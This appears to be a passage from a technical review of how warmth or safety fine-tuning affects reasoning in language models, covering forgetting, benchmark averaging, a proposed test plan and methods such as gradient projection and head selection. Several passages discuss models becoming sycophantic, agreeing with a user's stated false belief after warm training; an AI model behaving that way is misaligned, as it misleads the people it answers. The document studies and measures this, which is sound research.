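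In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for flips within a single RL run. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which reads images and text, on reasoning problems. Accuracy on held-out problems levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now failed kept rising, so losses increasingly offset new gains.

GRPO, the algorithm they used, allows this. When every sampled answer to a problem is right, they all get the same reward, so their advantages are zero. The problem then contributes nothing to the reward gradient, while updates from other problems still change the shared weights. In another run, Qin and colleagues rechecked problems on which every sampled answer had earlier been right. In 269 of 1,275 checks (21%), the model gave a mix of right and wrong answers.

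Chance could account for much of that figure. The main experiments sampled eight answers per problem. If a model has a 97% chance of success on each attempt and training changes nothing, it will still make at least one mistake in eight attempts 22% of the time. Chance also affects the count of once-solved problems. With random sampling, a model will solve more and more hard problems at least once over repeated tests, and it will fail some of them on the next test.

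Qin and colleagues provide better evidence with a controlled comparison. They retrained the same checkpoint on problems it had already mastered, either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. The longer the delay, the worse the model did on those problems compared with immediate retraining. This suggests that losses build up while the model isn't being retrained on them, although part of the gap may exist because immediate retraining made the model better than it was at the start.

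Accuracy can stay flat during social fine-tuning either because the model is stable or because it keeps learning to solve some problems while failing others it used to solve. Saving the result for every problem at several checkpoints helps distinguish the two.

### Collapses inside an average

Averages over whole benchmarks can hide much larger changes. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, separately on each of seven tasks, such as answering medical exam questions and working out what a pronoun refers to. They ran nine other benchmarks on each of the 14 tuned models and counted a change of at least 3 points as damage or improvement.

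Of the 126 results, 55 improved, 30 fell and 41 stayed within 3 points. Improvements were therefore almost twice as common as losses, yet 13 of the 14 models had damage on at least one benchmark. These are four of the cases for Qwen3.5-4B, with scores in per cent:

| Fine-tuned on | Mean of nine tests | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 64.0 → 74.8 | MATH-500: 53.2 → 44.8 |
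| WikiQA (ranking answers to questions) | 64.0 → 71.3 | TriviaQA: 47.7 → 35.9 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 64.0 → 61.9 | GSM8K: 93.0 → 57.1 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 64.0 → 56.4 | GSM8K: 93.0 → 1.1 |

The mean is most misleading in the pronoun case, where it fell by only 2.1 points while GSM8K fell by 35.9. After medical training, the mean fell by a noticeable 7.6 points, but nobody could have guessed from this that the model now got almost no school arithmetic right. The other eight tests had risen by 2.9 points on average.

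A change in how the models answered probably explains part of both the gains and the losses. Scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, rose from 50.6% to between 85% and 88% in all four cases. Training on four such different tasks is unlikely to have improved common sense by about the same amount each time, so the models may have learned to choose an option in the expected form. The medical model's score collapsed on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, but it still solved 26% of the harder MATH-500 problems, so it is very unlikely to have lost almost all its ability at arithmetic. Reading its wrong GSM8K answers would show whether it had stopped writing out its working.

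Abro and Tahir trained each model only once, and none of their tasks was social. Nineteen of the 30 falls were between 3 and 10 points. The smallest of these could be chance, because a 3-point change on 500 problems is less than two paired standard errors in the worked example. The collapses on GSM8K are far too large to be chance. A developer should therefore look at the worst result as well as the mean, and repeat the test before acting on a small fall.

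### Ability, default behaviour and execution

A longer list of benchmarks won't help if they all measure the same kind of thing. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, sort 28 benchmarks into three groups:

- **What a model can do** when the prompt is good, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
- **What it does by default**, such as how much it writes and whether it attempts a request that lacks some details.
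- **How well it carries out instructions**, such as using a required format, calling software tools and keeping commitments over several turns.

Researchers trained seven models with up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data. One 80-billion-parameter Qwen model looked stable after legal training, with relative gains of 0.4% on a harder version of MMLU and 0.7% on instruction following. But its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

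After SFT on legal data, the largest changes were often in default behaviour. Gemma models wrote 39% less and complied with 55% fewer requests that lacked details. Llama models became 17% worse at keeping track of a conversation over several turns. Changes were much smaller after DPO. Under matched training conditions, the average decline was 2.7% for DPO and 12.7% for SFT.

These groups help separate a lost ability from an unused one, but imperfectly, since a change of format can still lower an ability score. Changes in default behaviour aren't always harmful. Shorter replies may be an improvement, and social fine-tuning is meant to change some of a model's manner, so a developer has to decide in advance which changes count as damage.

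Thede and colleagues express every change as a percentage of the original score, which can make small changes look large. A fall from 20% to 18% accuracy counts as a 10% decline, the same as a fall from 80% to 72%. Their tests also don't vary the user's mood, so they could miss the errors that matter most for a warm model.

### Which tests would have missed the warmth effect?

Ibrahim and colleagues' results show that harm from warmth training can appear on one test but not on another. After warm training, Mistral-Small's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed at 70.5%, while its error rate on factual questions with written answers rose by 15.1 points. The two tests also cover different subjects, so the answer format may not be the only reason for the difference.

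The effect in Llama-8b would not have shown up on a test that used only questions without a social setting. Its error rate rose by 0.2 points on those questions and by 13.0 points when the user was sad. If one question in ten came from a sad user, the overall rise would still be only 1.5 points, too small for a 500-item test to detect reliably.

Averaging over tests would have made the effect smaller but not removed it. If two factual tests showed the average rise of 6.8 points on plain questions and eight other tests showed no change, the mean of all ten would rise by 1.4 points.

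Averaging over items was the least serious problem here, because losses outnumbered gains by enough to lower the score on each question set. In mathematics, however, GSM8K scores changed by less than 3 points in every model. Without counts of the answers that switched between right and wrong, we can't tell whether a few changed or many changed in both directions.

### A test plan for a social fine-tune

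A good test has to separate the effect of warmth from the effect of further training, and real changes from chance. It also has to include situations where a warm manner is likely to matter.

The developer keeps the original model and trains two copies, one on warm replies and one on neutral replies. A single model rewrites the same data to produce both sets, and the neutral copy serves as the control.

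**Training with several seeds makes the comparison more reliable.** A seed fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. If accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between one warm run and one neutral run has a standard error of 2.1 points from training alone. Adding test problems won't reduce this error, but using five runs of each lowers it to 0.9 points.

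**Use written problems in several forms.** The test should cover arithmetic, harder mathematics, logic and code, and the model should write out its solutions. Each problem appears in four forms. For the question of how many pencils are in seven packs of twelve, they could be:

| | No stated belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| **No emotion** | The question alone | "I think it's 74." |
| **Sadness** | "I've had an awful week." | "I've had an awful week. I think it's 74." |

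Two more forms of the question would make the results easier to interpret. One would add a neutral remark, such as "I'm writing this on the train", to test whether any extra sentence distracts the model. The other would add a correct belief, such as "I think it's 84", to test whether the model checks what the user says or has learned to contradict it.

**Compare the copies problem by problem.** The developer samples several answers to each version of a problem and records the share that are right. For problem i in form f, the harm from warmth is

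$$d_{i,f} = \text{accuracy}_{neutral}(i,f) - \text{accuracy}_{warm}(i,f)$$

The average of d over all problems gives the harm in that form. Subtracting the average for plain questions from the average for sad users shows how much sadness adds to the harm. With 3,000 problems, one answer to each and flips on 15% of them, the test could reliably detect a 2-point harm in one form. A difference between two forms would have to be about 2.8 points to be detected as reliably, if the results in the two forms are unrelated. Sampling more answers per problem would reduce the error that comes from random wording in the answers.

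The developer should run the original model twice on every problem to measure the background rate of flips, which is how often its answers change without training. They should then read a sample of flips in both directions to check for changes in format.

If a developer runs nine independent tests at the 5% level on an unchanged model, there is a 37% chance that at least one will look significant. The developer should therefore name the most important comparison before training and treat unexpected results in other comparisons as reasons to test again. For each test and form, the developer should report losses, gains and the net change with its interval, as well as any average.

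If the warm and neutral copies both score equally far below the original, further training in general probably caused the drop. If the warm copy scores lower than the neutral copy only when the user states a false belief, it has probably become more sycophantic. A gap between the two copies on plain problems that persists across seeds and prompts, and under a lenient scorer, would be the best evidence that warmth training had damaged reasoning itself.

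## Can social training be arranged to spare reasoning?

Developers can try to protect reasoning during social training by changing the gradient, the parts of the network they train, or the data. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly while training models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal concerns a small set of requests, while a warm manner affects every reply, so a method that works for refusals may not work for warmth or empathy.

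### An early test on emotional tasks

One older experiment did train models on emotion. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Both Matter*, used 268,234 examples from 88 datasets, with tasks that ranged from naming an emotion to comforting someone. They measured reasoning with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks where the answer must match the expected text exactly. These are the scores for LLaMA-2-Chat, a model with 7 billion parameters:

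| Training | Emotion perception | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 33.6 | 47.0 |
| All weights | 46.3 | 14.1 | 24.3 |
| All weights, with general data mixed in | 47.7 | 3.7 | 24.4 |
| One LoRA add-on | 74.6 | 31.1 | 36.7 |
| Eight routed add-ons | 76.9 | 35.6 | 46.2 |

In the last row, a small router sets how much each add-on contributes to a given input:

$$h = W_0 x + \sum_{i=1}^{8} \beta_i B_i A_i x$$

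W₀ is the original weight matrix, and each BᵢAᵢ is a LoRA add-on. Training on 5,000 general examples leads the router to give almost all its weight to the original network when the input is unrelated to emotion. If the original network gets 98% of the weight, the β values add up to 0.02, so the add-ons hardly affect the answer.

Much of the benefit came from using an add-on at all, since a single one without a router kept most of the reasoning score. The failure of mixed data is less informative than it looks, because general examples made up less than 2% of the mixture and the score of 3.7 under exact matching may partly reflect answers in the wrong form. When Zhao and colleagues removed the router's special training from the eight add-ons, the score fell to 15.5, but mixing in general data the ordinary way brought it back to 34.4.

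### The safety tax

Later work has concentrated on reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is named after the reasoning ability these models lose when developers train them to refuse harmful requests. They ran SFT on s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, for five passes through 1,000 examples. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs every harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long reasoning written by a DeepSeek-R1 model. The table shows percentages. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

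| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal left the model worse at these tests than it had been before it learned to reason at length. The short, fixed thoughts may have trained it to stop reasoning early on every kind of question. If so, the model still has the ability but doesn't use it. Training on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts would test this, but the experiment didn't include that control.

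In a second model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's own solutions, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suggest that data from a related model harms reasoning less. But the second model's rate of harmful answers also fell very little, from 50.7% to 42.1%, and methods can be compared fairly only if each model has learned the same amount of new behaviour.

### Projecting the gradient

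Sun and colleagues, who treat safety training as continual learning, developed a projection method called OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment). It takes a small reference dataset for each ability to be protected and computes the gradient of the ordinary loss on each one. It then turns these gradients into perpendicular directions of length one, u₁ to u_M, and removes the part of the new gradient that lies along them:

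$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \sum_{j=1}^{M} (g_s \cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

A sufficiently small step in this direction leaves the reference losses unchanged to first order. Of all directions with this property, it lowers the safety loss fastest. The guarantee does not extend to other abilities or to test scores, and the harm from curvature remains, as it did with PCGrad.

PCGrad changes gradients only when they conflict, but OGPSA also removes their overlap when they agree, so it prevents positive transfer as well as interference. Suppose the social gradient in the earlier toy example were (1, 2) and the reasoning gradient still (3, 1). Their inner product would be 5, and a social training step with η = 0.1 would lower the reasoning loss by 0.5. OGPSA would change the social gradient to (−0.5, 1.5), which would remove the reasoning gain and halve the progress on the social loss.

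The main experiments used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, with no mathematics. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary safety SFT lowered instruction following from 64.3% to 57.3%, while OGPSA kept it at 63.0%. Resistance to attacks was slightly lower with OGPSA, at 87.4% instead of 90.5%. In a Llama model trained by DPO, instruction following rose from 41.2% to 63.8% with OGPSA, but resistance to attacks had a larger drop, from 97.7% to 85.9%.

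The evidence on reasoning is thinner. OGPSA raised the tuned Qwen model's GSM8K score from 89.6% to 90.8% and its AIME 2024 score from 8.8% to 9.2%. Both gains are small enough to be chance. The mathematics results also lack a score from before safety training, so they do not show whether that training had harmed performance.

The reference directions need regular updates. Sun and colleagues recomputed them every 30 steps during SFT, which kept accuracy on short factual questions at 3.6%. With fixed directions, accuracy was 1.0%, barely above the 0.8% with ordinary SFT.

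### Projection during RL

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, apply projection to reasoning models trained by GRPO. The model answers harmful requests, mathematics problems, programming tasks and other questions with checkable answers in the same training run. The reasoning gradient g_r therefore comes from the correctness of the model's own answers, which avoids treating a change of style as damage. If the safety gradient conflicts with g_r, the method projects it as PCGrad does, which gives g̃_s. Unlike PCGrad, it leaves the reasoning gradient unprojected and adds it with a weight β. To first order, the safety part cannot reduce the reasoning reward. Curvature can still do so, and the theory limits the total loss T over a run:

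$$T \le \frac{L}{2} \sum_t \eta_t^2\, \|\tilde{g}_s + \beta g_r\|^2$$

L is the greatest curvature along the training path. If L is 4 and every combined gradient has length 1, the bound is 0.02 for 100 steps with η = 0.01, and 0.002 for 1,000 steps with η = 0.001, which cover the same distance. Smaller steps did not help in the toy example without projection, because the reasoning gradient turned as the model moved. Recomputing the projection at every step accounts for that turning. The bound assumes exact gradients and plain gradient steps, but real gradients are noisy estimates and Adam changes the direction of the steps.

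The method raised average safety scores in three DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, from 31.0 to 82.7, from 44.0 to 92.8 and from 65.8 to 94.3 respectively. Their average scores over five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge changed by only +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points. Although the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell only slightly, its accuracy on the programming test LiveCodeBench dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%. A version with 671 billion parameters lost 1.3 points on MMLU, but that comparison included no mathematics or code tests.

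It is uncertain how much of this success is due to projection. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on MATH-500 and 33.7% on LiveCodeBench with projection, and 90.6% and 32.5% without it. These differences are small, given that they come from single runs. Competing RL methods also lost only 2 to 6 points on average, in line with RL's tendency to interfere less than SFT.

### When the conflict is strong

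Projection protects reasoning by discarding part of the social update. When the cosine between the social and reasoning gradients is −0.9, projection removes 81% of the first-order progress on the social loss. At −0.99, it removes 98%. Training for longer could compensate, but every extra step adds harm to reasoning from the curvature of its loss.

To avoid such losses, SAVeR² selects the reasoning problems whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient. That keeps more of the safety gradient but weakens the protection, because the selection leaves out the problems most at risk. Suppose one problem has the gradient (3, 1) and another has (1, 1), while the social gradient is (−1, 2). The inner products are −1 and 1, so the method selects only the second problem and finds no conflict to remove. A social step with η = 0.1 then raises the loss on the first problem by 0.1.

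Projection also can't protect problems that a model already solves every time, since GRPO gets no gradient from them.

### Training only some attention heads

Instead of correcting every update, a developer can leave vulnerable parts of the network alone. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, do this for *attention heads*, the units that control how strongly each earlier token influences the current one. They give each head h a conflict score:

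$$C(h) = \frac{1 - \cos(g_{safe}, g_{util})}{2} \times \exp(\tilde{H}_{gen} - \tilde{H}_{safe})$$

The first factor is high when the safety gradient and the gradient for general ability point in opposite directions. To calculate the second, the researchers switch the head off and measure how much general accuracy and refusals change. H̃_gen and H̃_safe are the head's ranks on those two measures, from 0 to 1. If the cosine between the gradients is −0.2, H̃_gen is 0.9 and H̃_safe is 0.2, the score is 0.6 × e^0.7, or about 1.2. Swapping the ranks reduces it to 0.3, because the head then matters more for safety than for general ability.

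The team trained different groups of heads with LoRA and averaged the results over three seeds. The table shows GSM8K accuracy and average safety, in per cent.

| Heads trained | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, safety | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 67.2 | 91.0 | 57.3 |
| All | 20.8 | 90.6 | 24.2 | 88.7 |
| A random quarter | 75.7 | 94.4 | 71.4 | 78.6 |
| The quarter with most conflict | 68.8 | 91.8 | 36.2 | 77.3 |
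| The quarter with least conflict | 77.2 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 81.5 |
| All, with PCGrad | 71.0 | 89.8 | 88.2 | 77.0 |

Training fewer heads produced most of the benefit. In Llama, training the heads with the least conflict scored only 1.5 points higher than training a random quarter of them. In Qwen the difference was 12.4 points, which is better evidence for the conflict score. In a Mistral model, training the low-conflict heads did slightly worse on GSM8K than training random ones, and both reduced the original score by about a third.

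Some of the damage came from fully tuned models no longer writing out their working. Asked for the total number of frogs in two lakes, one with 45 and the other with 36, a fully tuned model skipped the steps and answered 66. The model with low-conflict training wrote them out and got 81. Cai and colleagues also found a fully tuned model that gave a correct answer without showing any working, so the lower scores do not prove that the models had lost the ability to reason.

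The diagnosis takes about a minute per head with 100 examples. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 heads, so diagnosing them all takes about 17 hours on one processor. The method also covers only one of the weight matrices in each head. It fixes the conflict map before training, although conflicts may move as the weights change.

### Freezing shared components

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a network that two tasks both rely on. For each task, they corrupted the input, estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the resulting error, and kept the 400 most important connections. When they trained a model on one task and tested it on another, the tasks tended to interfere more if they had more parts in common.

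They then froze the shared components and trained everything else. In nine tests on two models with at most 1 billion parameters, scores on the second task ended up 2 to 84% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, which had often lowered those scores. The tasks were sentiment classification, question answering and translation, so the tests did not directly measure multi-step reasoning.

Li and colleagues did not compare their selective freezing with freezing the same number of random components. That comparison matters because, in the attention-head experiment, training only a random quarter of the heads prevented most of Llama's performance loss. Li and colleagues also did not report scores on the new task, so freezing may have protected the old task by making the new one harder to learn.

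### Mixing in reasoning examples

Mixed training, the most obvious change to the data, prevented losses when the four subjects were mathematics, science, logic and code. But the added examples have to match the ability at risk. When Sun and colleagues mixed 10,000 general conversations into safety SFT, the Qwen model scored 23.6% on GPQA, compared with 34.2% after safety training alone, and its safety also declined. In the SAVeR² experiments, by contrast, the added examples were reasoning problems with checkable answers, and leaving them out lowered LiveCodeBench accuracy by 3.6 points.

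Training for warmth should also include problems from sad or mistaken users, paired with correct answers, because plain mathematics problems give a model no practice at disagreeing kindly. The tone can vary by subject, as in the adaptive replies of Shi and colleagues, provided every example is factually correct.

### Answers in the model's own words

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) test whether damage to reasoning comes from imitating another writer. Before training, they ask the model to rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. They keep the original text if the rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions.

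The model, s1.1-7B, averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks before safety training. The table shows the results for three safety datasets under the same training settings.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, own words | Safety, original text | Safety, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

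Rewriting may have produced the large gain on DirectRefusal by replacing the dataset's short, nearly identical thoughts with more varied ones, which is a simpler explanation than familiar wording. On STAR-1, which already contains careful reasoning, the gain was only 3.4 points. Even with rewriting, the model lost at least 9 points on every dataset.

Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. Five passes through a whole dataset may therefore be far more training than refusal needs, and a shorter run could preserve more reasoning than a rewrite would. The same may be true of warmth, since Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth measure levelled off after two passes.

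### Leaving out surprising tokens

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, keep the original examples but exclude from the loss any token with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning that the model gave it a probability below 0.4. This removes 20 to 24% of tokens.

Models were trained on either programming or competition mathematics and tested on other tasks, including arithmetic and science questions. After ordinary SFT on programming, Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 34.7% of its original performance on the other tasks. It lost 0.2% when the surprising tokens were left out. Training on the model's own correct answers worked as well, but took 16.8 GPU-hours to prepare, compared with 4.5 minutes for leaving out the surprising tokens.

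The ordinary runs were a weak baseline because they used settings a developer would have rejected. In all four main comparisons, covering two models and two subjects, these runs lowered the score even on the subject being trained.

This method could also remove the warmth that the training is meant to teach. If a model usually starts with the answer, it will assign a low probability to the opening words of "I'm so sorry you're going through this", and the filter will leave them out. Later warm words may survive, because sympathy becomes more predictable once the sentence has begun. Wu and colleagues did not train a social behaviour, so it is unknown how much warmth would remain.

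### Why familiar data makes a smaller update

When a model is trained on a token to which it assigns probability p, the gradient that raises the token's score has size 1 − p. This is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.9 when p is 0.1, so a surprising token changes the weights much more than a familiar one. If many surprising tokens come from another writer's style, they also push the weights in a common direction that has little to do with the behaviour being taught.

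The size of the social gradient affects both sources of harm in the Taylor expansion. If the gradient shrinks to a third of its length, the harm from conflict falls to a third and the harm from curvature to a ninth. In the original toy example, the rise in the reasoning loss would drop from 0.2 to about 0.044 without any change in the gradient's direction.

The Adam optimizer complicates this argument because it would largely undo any equal shrinkage of all gradients. Familiar text may still change the weights less, since its weaker gradient signals are more likely to cancel out between batches. Wu and colleagues attribute the better retention to smaller weight changes, but Joshi and colleagues found that measures of weight change did not distinguish runs that forgot badly from runs that did not.

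Projection, freezing and training fewer heads also make the update smaller, so an experimenter has to rule out that lowering the learning rate or stopping earlier would have spared reasoning just as well.

### Costs and baselines

The table compares scores without and with each method. The results are percentages correct, except in the masking row, which gives a change in performance.

| Method | Result on reasoning | Data needed for the protected ability | Extra cost |
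|---|---|---|---|
| OGPSA | GSM8K: 89.6 → 90.8 | 200 examples per direction | 61% more training time than SFT |
| Projection in SAVeR² | MATH-500: 90.6 → 93.1 | Reasoning problems throughout training | Separate gradients during training |
| Low-conflict heads, compared with random heads | Qwen on GSM8K: 71.4 → 83.8 | 100 to 500 questions | About a minute per head |
| Freezing shared components | Not tested | Examples of each task | Tracing both tasks before training |
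| Rewriting in the model's own words | Average: 18.5 → 48.7 (DirectRefusal), 40.7 → 44.1 (STAR-1) | None | One rewrite of the data |
| Masking surprising tokens | Change on other tasks: −34.7% → −0.2% | None | 4.5 to 8 minutes of preparation |

None of these comparisons shows that the methods beat ordinary training that has been tuned to balance old and new abilities. Cai and colleagues and Xie and colleagues used identical settings with and without their methods, which isolates each method's effect but may make the ordinary run far too aggressive. OGPSA was compared with a gentler baseline, since ordinary SFT lowered the Qwen model's MMLU score by only 1.5 points, and the tests included LoRA, weight averaging and mixed data. Sun and colleagues still leave stronger baselines with matched computation to future work.

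Projection, head selection and freezing all depend on which abilities the developer thinks to include. Factual accuracy under OGPSA was 1.2% when the reference set contained only helpful answers and 3.7% when it contained truthful answers. But protection can spread further than expected. Factual accuracy was 3.4% with a reference set of school mathematics alone, and PCGrad preserved most of Qwen's GSM8K score with a reference set drawn from MMLU.

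Rewriting and masking don't require a list of abilities, but neither stops a model from learning something harmful from the replies themselves. GPT-4o, for example, made more errors after Ibrahim and colleagues trained it on warm replies it had written itself.

A developer could first try the methods that take the least work: training on correct, warm replies in the model's own words, adding reasoning examples to the training mixture, and testing several learning rates. Saving a checkpoint from each run at the same warmth score would make the comparison fair. Projection or head selection would be worth the extra work only if it gave higher reasoning scores than these methods at that warmth score.
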